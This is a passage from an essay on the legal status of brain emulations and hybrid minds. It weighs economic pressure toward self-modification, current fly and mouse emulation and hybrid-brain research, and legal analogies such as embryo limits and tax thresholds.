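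Permanent status does not have to pass to copies, but preventing that would be difficult. Moving software to a new computer usually means copying it and deleting the old version, so a strict rule that copies cannot inherit status could end Mara's whenever she changed servers. The law could instead let only one running copy keep the status. But if a technician started two copies at the same moment, only one would be a person, for no reason that either could discover by examining herself.

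If every copy did inherit the status and the number of minds doubled every year, one mind with the status would become more than a million in 20 years. The copies could also replace their modules much faster than Mara did. A company that wanted a designed mind with full legal standing could copy Mara in the morning and replace all of the copy's remaining human-derived modules by the evening. It could truthfully say that the result had a human lineage, even if nothing in its structure, memories or character came from Ruth.

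## Economic pressure on emulations to modify themselves

Mara has needed no reason to replace a module every month, but an emulation who had to earn a living might have a strong one if engineered parts made her cheaper to run or better at her job. Several writers have tried to work out how far this economic pressure would push emulations away from the human form. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how brains work and how soon anyone will understand them.

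### The mindless outsourcers

The most extreme scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He presents it as something that could happen and doesn't predict that it will. It goes like this:

1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single modules and connect them to modules from other emulations, perhaps after some training.
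3. Modules that follow a shared standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes the rest to adopt a standard too.
4. Emulations stop doing things for themselves. They rent arithmetic when they do their accounts, hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and let an executive module read their goals and manage their affairs.
5. Emulations that keep their own abilities become like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

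There might then be no place in the economy for minds like ours, though single modules and vast colonies of them might do well. If none of these were conscious, Bostrom says, the society would be rich but nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth. He objects to that outcome, though he has no objection to minds that run on silicon.

Competition among emulations could be harsh because they can copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers could grow faster than the economy, which would push incomes down towards the cost of staying alive. Suppose Mara earns $100 a day and pays $95 for computing. A rival who rents a service to do arithmetic needs 10% less computing, so she pays $85.50. If competition lowers the daily wage to $90, the rival has $4.50 left over, but Mara is $5 short.

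Bostrom concedes that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind. A maths module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need to fit the same executive module, which would make trade in standard parts almost unworkable. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

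He also points to the economics of firms. In the field's classic work, a 1937 article, Ronald Coase argued that a company does a job itself when finding and dealing with an outside supplier would cost more than it saved. By the same reasoning, Mara would keep her own arithmetic if communicating with a rented module used up the savings. Nobody can estimate those costs yet, because nobody has separated a module from a human mind.

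### Hanson's limited tweaks

Robin Hanson assumes nearly the opposite, that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than limited tweaks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares making an emulation to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, although they might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting.

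Low wages might even discourage some additions. When labour is cheap, employers use more of it and spend less on tools, so Hanson expected poorly paid emulations to seem less like cyborgs. This reasoning applies to modules that raise output at extra cost, but a module that makes Mara cheaper to run becomes more attractive as her wages fall.

Hanson defended his assumption on a mailing list against Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought brains were highly modular. Smigrodzki cited brain–machine interfaces, which can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson replied that this one result didn't show that the brain is any more modular than ordinary software. He compared the brain to decades-old financial programs that survive only as machine code, without their readable source code. His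 reply seems right about this example, since sending commands to a limb is very different from separating someone's judgment from their memories.

Even limited tweaks could change an emulation a great deal. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out that researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died. Existing drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration. Researchers could confine these effects to one brain region in an emulation, which would have no body to suffer side effects. Alexander worried most about employers controlling their workers' reward centres, and he thought such workers would resemble humans only superficially.

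Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make workers more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who ignore office relationships often lose out to those who don't. He expects that repairing and reusing the brain's existing modules will make more sense than starting again, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

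A later Overcoming Bias post, *How Human Are Meditators?*, considers one plausible target for cuts, the default mode network. This set of brain regions becomes active when the mind wanders, and it also helps people remember their past, imagine their future and work out what others are thinking. An employer might want less of it. Hanson notes that experienced meditators try to quieten the same network and regard this as spiritual progress, so it isn't obvious that emulations with less of it would have lost anything valuable. But if Mara turned hers down far enough, she could lose some of the memory and planning that matter for continuity and capacity while keeping all 1,000 original modules.

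### How long the assumption could last

Hanson and Bostrom partly disagree about timing. Hanson accepted in 1994 that his upload era would end once people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially, merge copies or split off partial minds. In his book, he assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. That assumption now looks unlikely to hold, because AI systems already do much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

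If advanced AI comes first, it could speed up the neuroscience that Hanson expected to be slow. Researchers are already building AI agents for brain research, such as *BrainPilot* (2026). *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a way to model neurons in a monkey's visual system and automatically turn the models' behaviour into descriptions that people can read. An AI agent could test any number of images on such a model with almost no effort before anyone ran an experiment on an animal. The paper leaves open whether agents can discover anything new this way.

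A human emulation would be a much better test subject, because researchers could record every simulated neuron and replay the same moment as often as they liked. Hanson's assumption would therefore be most doubtful soon after the first emulation started running. It might still hold for a while, since knowing what a neuron responds to is very different from knowing how to redesign a mind.

Brains also wouldn't have to stay mysterious for long for Hanson's forecast to be correct. He expects the era to last only a year or two in calendar time, although an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 to 2,000 years. A legislature that wanted its origin rule to work for decades would need brains to stay mysterious for much longer than that.

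If designed minds came first, emulations would also have to compete with them from the start. Chalmers thinks people will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. On one route he describes, they would be scanned first and enhanced afterwards.

### Selection among copies

Employers might be able to improve emulations without understanding the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a process of trial and error in which they could train thousands or millions of copies of one worker in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but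 a few might make them more productive.

Small gains could compound quickly. If each round of modification raised productivity by 1%, productivity would double after 70 rounds. Shulman argues that in a market where wages barely cover computing costs, even a modest advantage would let one line of emulations outbid the others for hardware. Competition could therefore force emulations to adopt useful changes, even ones that increased their risk of insanity or altered their values.

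The process works best with copies who don't mind being deleted. Shulman expects it to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that keeping values the same across a large group is expensive. Copies that specialise in different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and replacing them all with copies of one mind would lose what they had learned. He thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits.

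That is a good objection to very large superorganisms but a weak one to the experiments, because a company could buy the rights to an improved emulation under an ordinary contract. Hanson himself expects strong selection among copies. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he told the bioethicist James Hughes that the only way to avoid it would be to severely limit how many copies anyone could make.

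### Artificial cortex and merged minds

A hybrid mind could also arise without a scan. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine an *exocortex*, an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. As the biological brain aged and failed, the exocortex could gradually take over until the person existed only there.

Sotala and Valpola base this on three assumptions. The first is that the cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm throughout, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds of different ones. The second is that scientists already understand fairly well how different parts of the cortex compete to produce attention. The third is that the cortex can move information from one area to another by itself. There is some evidence for the first. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals into the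 region that normally handles hearing, that region developed visual representations.

The hardware for joining two brains is a long way off. Sotala and Valpola estimate that it would need at least millions of connections, but an implant they cite had 96 electrodes. Two emulations on the same computer would not need this hardware, because software could connect their simulated neurons.

An economist who merged with a physicist might notice links between their subjects that neither could have seen alone. If merging made workers more productive, emulations with little attachment to their own identity would earn more and could afford more copies. Sotala and Valpola suggest that such "coalescence-ready" minds might come to dominate. They also list reasons to refuse to merge, including privacy, conflicting values and the danger that an enemy has designed the other mind as a saboteur.

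They leave open whether one mind can acquire another's knowledge without also acquiring its values. If so, Mara could buy a physicist's knowledge and still care about the same things. Otherwise, each purchase might change what she wants to buy next.

The exocortex is awkward for an origin rule because nobody ever makes a copy. Someone could begin as a human citizen and end up entirely in engineered hardware without ever being an emulation in the strict sense. They would have a better claim to continuity than Mara, whose mind moved into a computer all at once, but a module count would include nothing copied from their brain.

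These models support the conclusion that if copying is cheap, wages are close to subsistence and some modifications cut costs, minds that accept those modifications will probably spread. The models can't predict how fast, because none of them includes a measured rate at which engineers would find useful changes. They also can't show that minds divide into tradeable modules, as Bostrom's scenario assumes.

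### Taxing outsourcing

Bostrom says that if his scenario were the default, a society could ban outsourcing. That would be expensive, because he assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and subsidise "eudaemonic" minds, which stay conscious and keep interests such as friendship and play. Emulations would then outsource only where it brought the largest gains, and the government could set the tax high enough for human-like minds to thrive.

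He gives three reasons why people's own spending might not protect such minds. More productive minds might steal from them or lobby for unfair laws. Human-like minds or their descendants might change their values. And even if everyone wanted human-like minds to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution would make so little difference that most people would leave it to others.

Bostrom thinks only a *singleton* could make the policy last, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading states. If only one country taxed outsourcing, it would grow more slowly than its rivals, and in an economy of emulations it could fall behind very quickly. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the first will be about six times as large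 after a year. Bostrom admits that a singleton could also become a permanent global tyranny.

Like an origin rule, the tax would require officials to sort minds. They would have to decide which minds were eudaemonic and how much each one outsourced. However, a mistake would cost Mara money, but she would keep her legal personhood. The tax could also rise gradually as she outsourced more, instead of depending on a single module.

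### What an origin rule would do to the incentives

Under a lineage rule, Mara keeps her status whatever she installs, so the rule doesn't discourage her from modifying herself. If each engineered module saves her $40 a year after its cost, she has a reason to replace all 1,000 of her modules.

Suppose an emulation has 1,000 modules and loses her legal status if she replaces more than 500 of them. She would give up $30,000 a year to keep that status, and replacing the second 500 modules would save her only $20,000 a year, so she stops at 500, as people often do near a legal threshold. If each module saved $70 a year, replacing the second 500 would save her $35,000, and she would replace them all, since she would lose no further status after the 501st.

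By contrast, Bostrom's tax, if set at $50 a year for each engineered module, would discourage even the first $40 replacement. It wouldn't stop the $70 replacements, but it would raise money from them.

If Mara became someone's property, the $30,000 in savings would go to her owner, so she would have an excellent reason to stop at 500. Her employer might have an equally good reason to push her past it. Hanson's work suggests that the employer's gain could be small, because an emulation paid little more than the cost of her hardware is hardly more expensive than one who is owned. Still, a threshold rule meant to keep emulations human would reward whoever came to own the ones that changed too much.

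Emulations could also get round the threshold. In Bostrom's scenario, the traded modules come from other emulations, so a mind assembled from the modules of 1,000 different people would be entirely human-derived. It would pass a test that accepted modules from any human original, even if it was the kind of mind Bostrom fears. Mara could also pass by keeping all her own modules idle and renting the ones she needed. A legislature could count only modules in regular use, but it would then have to define how often she must use them.

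The threshold would affect designed minds too. Ivo would have a reason to install Mara's modules even if they made him slower, or to pretend that he had. A rule based on present features would give him no such reason. If officials could measure the features it protected, the rule would discourage only changes that damaged them, which is closer to what Bostrom wants.

If the pressure to modify is as strong as Bostrom fears, a threshold rule might preserve a group of recognisably human emulations with a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Bostrom counts that as a disaster even if the group never dies out, because other minds would consume resources that the group could have put to better use. A lineage rule would still cover the modified emulations and their copies, but in time many of them might no longer be conscious.

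## What present-day brain emulations and hybrid brains are made of

The case of Mara assumes that an emulation starts as a complete copy, with all 1,000 of her first modules coming from Ruth. The nearest thing to an emulation so far didn't start as a complete copy. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of it in a virtual world. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and begins to eat. Part of what drives it is a model of a real fly's brain, but much of the rest didn't come from a fly.

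### A fruit fly in a simulated body

Eon mostly combined models that other researchers had already published. The table is based on the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026).

| Part of the fly | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of about 139,000 neurons | Microscope images of an adult female's brain | Measured |
| Whether each connection excites or inhibits | Machine-learning predictions | Inferred |
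| How a neuron responds to input | One simple equation for every neuron | Assumed |
| Visual motion pathway | Measured wiring, plus training on a visual task | Measured and trained |
| Body with 87 joints | X-ray scan of a fly, run in a physics simulator | Measured and engineered |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate walking flies | Engineered |
| Link between brain and body | Settings chosen by hand | Engineered |

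The brain model comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. In the model, input raises a neuron's voltage V, which decays back towards a resting level. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Between firings, V follows τ·dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I, where I is the input and τ sets how slowly V decays. The model leaves out differences in real neurons' shapes, ion channels and chemical surroundings.

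Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between the body and the brain. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon Systems uses only a handful. Two control turning, for example, and another sets forward speed. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The model also receives visual signals, but the company calls these somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does.

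It is therefore hard to say how much of the behaviour comes from the copied brain. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them until the fly walked. The worm has only 302 neurons, none of which evolved to move six legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks a random network might do as well. The article also reports that Eon trained its link by trial and error, as Brunton did, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Eon had not released the code for the link when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, so outsiders couldn't check.

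Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives an accuracy of 95% for the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investment site, gives 91% for the embodied fly. Eon's own account includes neither figure and describes no test that could produce one. Shiu's team did test the earlier model. They activated taste neurons in the software, noted which other neurons should respond or trigger feeding, and checked these predictions in living flies. These tests are good evidence that the wiring explains a few reflexes, and Brunton's worm doesn't undermine that evidence. But they don't show how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

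The virtual fly also can't learn, because its connections don't change with experience. It therefore lacks the plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues require even of a minimal emulation. Hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing too. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

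If engineers built Mara in the same way, she would be a hybrid mind in month 0. A defender of the origin rule could reply that an equation for neurons is no more part of her than the paper is part of a photocopied letter. That reply seems right if the equation describes Ruth's neurons correctly. It is less convincing for a trained controller that determines how Mara walks or speaks, because Ruth had her own way of doing both.

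### From flies to mice and people

Better maps could make later fly emulations less of a mixture. In September 2026, researchers at Google, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published the wiring of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system. Nexithon Technologies reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections, although only 40.1% of those connections have proofread neurons at both ends. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers could use copied wiring for some of what Eon set by hand. Fly emulations may therefore change in the opposite direction to Mara, as copied parts gradually replace engineered ones. The data are also easy to reuse, and within days of the release hobbyists were running the nervous system inside Minecraft and Doom.

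Emulating a whole mouse brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, which has 70 million neurons, almost 600 times as many. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

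The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully proofread 104 of its neurons. Some supercomputers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but those simulations tested the hardware, and no person's wiring was available to copy.

The other problem is recording how each neuron behaves while the animal is alive, which money alone won't solve. In mice, the best methods record about a million neurons at once, around 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, flies and fish in enough detail to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its function, then using that relationship to infer how unrecorded mammalian neurons function.

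This would affect Mara more than the fly's simulated legs do. Her wiring would come from Ruth, but a machine-learning system trained on other brains would have estimated the response settings of many of her neurons. If the estimates were good, she might still think and remember as Ruth did. But no scan of Ruth would contain those settings, so a registrar counting copied parts would have to decide whether to include accurate estimates.

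### Networks fitted to brain activity

Other researchers train a network to predict a brain's activity without copying its wiring. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded activity in the visual cortex of mice watching video clips. Their main training data consisted of about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. The network learned to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the animal's movements and pupils. It also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns unlike the natural videos it had been trained on.

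The network has a large core trained on data from several mice and a small section for each individual. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and fit only a new section, which takes much less data. Most of the new mouse's model therefore comes from other mice.

Stanford's digital brain project, announced in November 2026, will attempt something similar with people, at a much coarser scale. The team plans to collect about 140 hours of data from each volunteer. The Transmitter reports that it will combine MRI with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Private donors are funding the project, and it is still unclear how useful or feasible it will be.

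Suppose researchers recorded every neuron in Ruth's visual cortex for years and trained a network to predict their activity. Engineers chose the network's layers and the way it learns, which makes it look designed. But almost every number inside it depends on Ruth, and it might predict her neurons better than a model built from her wiring with crude equations. Under the definition in the first section, whether the network is an emulation depends on whether it follows the same rule as the brain, and good predictions can't settle that. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, so two networks that work quite differently could match the same data.

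Stimulating neurons and checking the response would rule out some of the wrong networks. With enough of these experiments, a fitted network could gradually become an emulation without anyone copying a connection. Eon's visual model already falls between a fitted network and an emulation, since its wiring came from a fly and its other settings from training. For now, networks fitted to activity are better classed as designed. There is little reason to think that anyone's life has continued in them, and they are weak evidence of consciousness because they needn't work as the brain does. Both reasons would weaken as the fit improved.

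### Replicas of human behaviour

Centaur is one of two well-known systems that use only what people say and do. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a language model made by Meta on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In tests on participants it had not seen, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the option each person chose, and it beat specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment.

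Centaur models people in general, whereas Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate specific individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model the full transcript of a person's interview and asked it to predict how that person would answer survey questions.

The agents matched people's answers to a long-running US social survey 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The headline accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. The agents did worse at predicting how people would behave in economic games, with a comparable score of 66%.

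Such an agent might get through some of Rothblatt's interviews about beliefs and values, but it is about as far from an emulation as a replica can be, because everything specific to the person is in a transcript of a few thousand words. With a different transcript, the same language model would imitate someone else.

Centaur is also plainly a designed system, and it sometimes behaves very unlike a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. But training it on human choices also made its internal activity better at predicting human brain scans, even though it was never trained on any scans. A designed system can therefore become somewhat more brain-like by learning to behave like us, and a law that tested for resemblance to a brain might eventually cover some of these systems.

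### Mice with a human cortex

The most literal hybrid brains are in mice. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford described "xenocortical" mice, whose cortex consists mostly of human cells. The researchers altered the animals' genes so that about 98% of the cortex and hippocampus never developed, then filled the gap a few days after birth with organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) reports that in seven mice measured three months later, the human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume. It had connected to the thalamus and other deep parts of the brain.

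Such a brain is about 92% human by volume of cortex. Pașca told NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that the altered mice were missing half of their brain volume before the transplant and that the human tissue largely filled the space, which suggests that a little under half of the whole brain is human by volume. The share is much smaller by number of neurons, because the team removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added only about 4 million human ones. If an ordinary mouse has 70 million neurons, these mice have about 60 million, of which roughly 7% are human. Under a 50% threshold, whether the same animal counted as human-derived would depend on what officials measured.

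We can't learn much from those percentages about what the mice can do. In a maze that required them to remember where they had just been, ordinary and xenocortical mice did better than chance, and mice with an empty cortex didn't. The human cells had apparently restored some of the memory that ordinary mice have. On another test of learning, the xenocortical mice did as badly as the mice with an empty cortex. Lack of oxygen damaged the xenocortical mice's human tissue and gave them trouble walking, which ordinary mice didn't have, so they may be useful for studying cerebral palsy.

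Nita Farahany, a law professor who sat unpaid on the study's outside advisory board, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth found no sign of human-like abilities in the xenocortical mice. Slow waves of activity crossed the human tissue, resembling activity in the cortex of a mid-pregnancy fetus more than in that of an awake animal. Farahany and Seth think the answer to what it is like to be one of these mice "may well be: nothing at all". They are not certain, because some theories hold that deeper parts of the brain are enough for basic experience. The xenocortical mice also spent less time in the middle of a test chamber than either of the other groups, which researchers usually read as a sign of anxiety.

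The team stopped when the human cells were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection that some researchers treat as a marker of consciousness. Farahany agreed with stopping then, but asked NPR whether an animal on its way to becoming conscious already has interests that should count. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who wasn't involved, was more worried about larger and longer-lived animals.

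Farahany and Seth want independent reviews before researchers let the tissue mature further or move to a new species, and whenever an animal shows abilities its species normally lacks. They also want regular reports on the animals' welfare and behaviour. They give much less weight to whether researchers added the cells before or after birth, a distinction that some American laws rely on. Their proposal is close to the present-features approach, since it depends on how the animal's mind has changed. They acknowledge that this creates a problem, because nobody can find out what a new kind of hybrid can do without making one.

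Like Ivo, the mice started out nonhuman and took in human parts. But Ivo's modules carried Mara's mental machinery, while the organoids in the mice grew from donated cells and contain nobody's memories or character. A mouse could therefore have an entirely human cortex and still have no claim to continue a human life.

### What flies and mice leave open

The line between copied and designed brains is already blurred in how they are built, and the virtual fly is a clearer example than any chatbot. This has caused little legal confusion so far, because nobody needs to decide whether a virtual fly or a language model given an interview transcript is somebody's surviving self. The hard cases would involve a mind that remembers being a particular person, which no present system comes close to doing.

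Mara's claim to be Ruth depends mostly on whether a scan would preserve old memories, and a fly emulation that can't form memories can't show that. The mice can't show what happens when part of one person's mind joins another's. Neither animal can describe what a change was like, so even after a successful replacement we would have to guess at its experience from its behaviour.

Fly emulations could help show whether brains divide into modules at all. Researchers could replace one region of an emulation with an engineered network and see whether the rest still worked as before. If that failed in a brain of 139,000 neurons, Mara's monthly replacements would look much less realistic. Success would still fall far short of showing that anyone could do the same to the parts of a human brain involved in memory and planning.

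## How existing law draws lines through gradual change

An American who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, although nobody thinks her judgment will improve overnight. Hardly anyone disputes that cutoff. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is no more arbitrary, but after about 25 years with little dispute, scientists and regulators began pressing to move it. A limit on how far Mara may change could be accepted like the voting age or contested like the embryo limit.

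### Precise rules and open standards

A legislature first has to choose how much to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes laws by when their content is set. The content of a *rule* is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, while the content of a *standard* is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail separately. A limit of 500 engineered modules and a weighted score for memory, character, skill and structure would both be rules, though the second is much more complicated.

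A precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard, because someone has to research the answer beforehand, but a standard costs more to use, because each person needs advice and each court has to work out the answer again. Suppose a precise test for emulations costs $10 million to develop and $200 per mind to apply, while a vague one costs $1 million to draft and $5,000 per hearing. The precise test becomes cheaper after 1,875 cases. A country with a dozen emulations might leave the matter to judges, but emulations can copy themselves, so it could pass 1,875 cases quickly.

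A common complaint about standards is that people can't know in advance what the law requires. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott thinks some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. English police can stop an outdoor rave if the music is likely to cause local people serious distress. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Endicott imagines a million rave organisers who come to court one after another, each of whom played the same music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first is plainly guilty and the last plainly innocent, so at some point the judge has to convict one organiser and acquit the next, whose music was practically as loud. Endicott concludes that judges sometimes have a duty to settle a case even though the law doesn't determine the answer.

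He has also argued that precise rules can be arbitrary. English law punishes parents for neglecting a child but sets no minimum age for leaving one at home alone. With a fixed age, courts would convict some careful parents and excuse some careless ones. A module limit would be arbitrary in the same way, since it would treat replacing a module that handles balance exactly like replacing one that handles memory.

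### Embryos with human and animal DNA

A British statute already classifies embryos by how human they are. In 2008 Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 to cover *human admixed embryos*, which contain both human and animal material. Researchers need a licence to make one and can't let it develop for more than 14 days. Nobody may place one in a woman or an animal.

Most of the definition depends on how scientists made the embryo. It covers, for example, an animal egg with a human nucleus and a human embryo with any animal DNA or even a single animal cell added. A final category covers every other embryo with both human and animal DNA in which "the animal DNA is not predominant".

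The British Act therefore treats the two directions of change differently, applying a lineage test to embryos that began as human and a threshold test to those that didn't. A law on digital minds might do the same, with modules in place of cells. Mara would then count as mixed from her first engineered part and stay mixed whatever she added later. Ivo would become mixed only in month 500, when his engineered modules stopped outnumbering his human-derived ones.

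It gives no percentage for "predominant" and no method of measurement. Counting cells and weighing DNA could give different answers, as volume and neuron counts did for Stanford's mice. The answer could also change as an embryo grows, because human and animal cells may multiply at different rates. An embryo in which animal DNA predominates is outside the fertility regulator's remit, and the Home Office's rules on animal research apply only at a later stage of development. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences urged the two authorities to work together to avoid gaps and overlaps.

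The line has held mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. In 2008 the regulator licensed three British teams to put human nuclei into animal eggs. Two soon failed to get funding, and many researchers had already turned to reprogrammed adult cells, which need no eggs. Even if the work had flourished, those embryos would have fallen under one of the named categories, so nobody would have had to measure anything.

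Experiments that add human cells to animal embryos test the definition further. In 2021 researchers in China and the United States reported injecting 25 human stem cells into each of 132 monkey embryos, a few of which survived for almost three weeks. Human cells remained a small minority, so British law would have classed the embryos as animal, but better methods could raise the share of human cells. Mara's case differs because she would have good reason to dispute her classification in court, which an embryo can't do.

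### The 14-day limit

The limit for ordinary human embryos is much more precise. Researchers must stop when the *primitive streak* appears, or after 14 days if that is earlier. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended this limit in 1984, and Parliament put it into the 1990 Act after MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

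The committee had reasons for choosing this stage. An embryo rarely splits into twins after the streak appears, so some people think an individual begins then. The embryo also has no nervous system yet and can't feel pain. But Warnock accepted that there were reasons to choose other stages too, and she wanted a fixed number of days largely because inspectors could check it and the public could trust it. In Kaplow's terms, Parliament did the work of settling the argument when it made the rule, so applying the rule takes very little effort.

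The rule also hardly restricted scientists at first, because they couldn't keep embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The rule was now preventing experiments scientists wanted to do, particularly on the third and fourth weeks of development, when many pregnancies fail and researchers can rarely obtain tissue.

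In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden work and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure in late 2024. Supporters argue that a 28-day limit would let researchers learn how the main organs begin to form, and that after 28 days tissue from ended pregnancies becomes easier to study. Opponents can fairly ask why further useful experiments wouldn't justify another extension. In Britain the change would need an Act of Parliament, which takes longer than revising a regulator's guideline.

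Embryo models, which scientists make from stem cells without an egg or sperm, cause a different problem. In 2023 a team in Israel grew some that resembled a 14-day embryo, but their age can't be counted from fertilisation because they were never fertilised. A voluntary British code of 2024 leaves the time limit for each project to an oversight committee, so embryos are now governed by a rule and their engineered near-copies by a standard. Mara and Ivo could easily end up under a similar pair of laws, at least until the copies became so close to the originals that the distinction seemed pointless.

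### Crowding below a threshold

Unlike embryos under the 14-day limit, people respond to legal limits that affect them. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied income tax records from Pakistan, where crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. A self-employed person who earned 300,000 rupees paid 5%, or 15,000 rupees, while one who earned slightly more paid 7.5%, or about 22,500. Anyone who earned between 300,000 and roughly 308,000 would have had more left after tax by earning only 300,000.

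Taxpayers gathered just below the thresholds. But about 90% of wage earners in the losing ranges just above them, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed there, didn't respond. Some presumably couldn't adjust their pay, and others may not have noticed the incentive.

French firms do something similar at 50 employees, when they take on duties such as setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 manufacturing firms with 49 workers and only 160 with 50. They estimated that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. Later work by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues suggests that many of the firms at 49 were under-reporting their size. A limit on engineered modules could likewise affect how many modules emulations declare more than how many they install.

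The effect on emulations could be large if they could choose freely how much of their minds to replace. Suppose an emulation earns 100 with her original mind and 1 more for each per cent of it she replaces. At 50% she loses her legal status, which is worth 30 to her.

| Share replaced | Income | Income minus the value of lost status |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 49% | 149 | 149 |
| 50% | 150 | 120 |
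| 65% | 165 | 135 |
| 79% | 179 | 149 |
| 100% | 200 | 170 |

With 49% of her mind replaced, she has 149. She would have less than that from 50% to 78%, the same at 79%, and more only above 79%. If she can replace everything, she should, because she would have 170. If technical problems prevent her from going past 79%, she should stop at 49%. A rule meant to keep emulations human would therefore give nobody a reason to stop between 49% and 100%, and would give the largest reward to those who kept nothing of their original minds.

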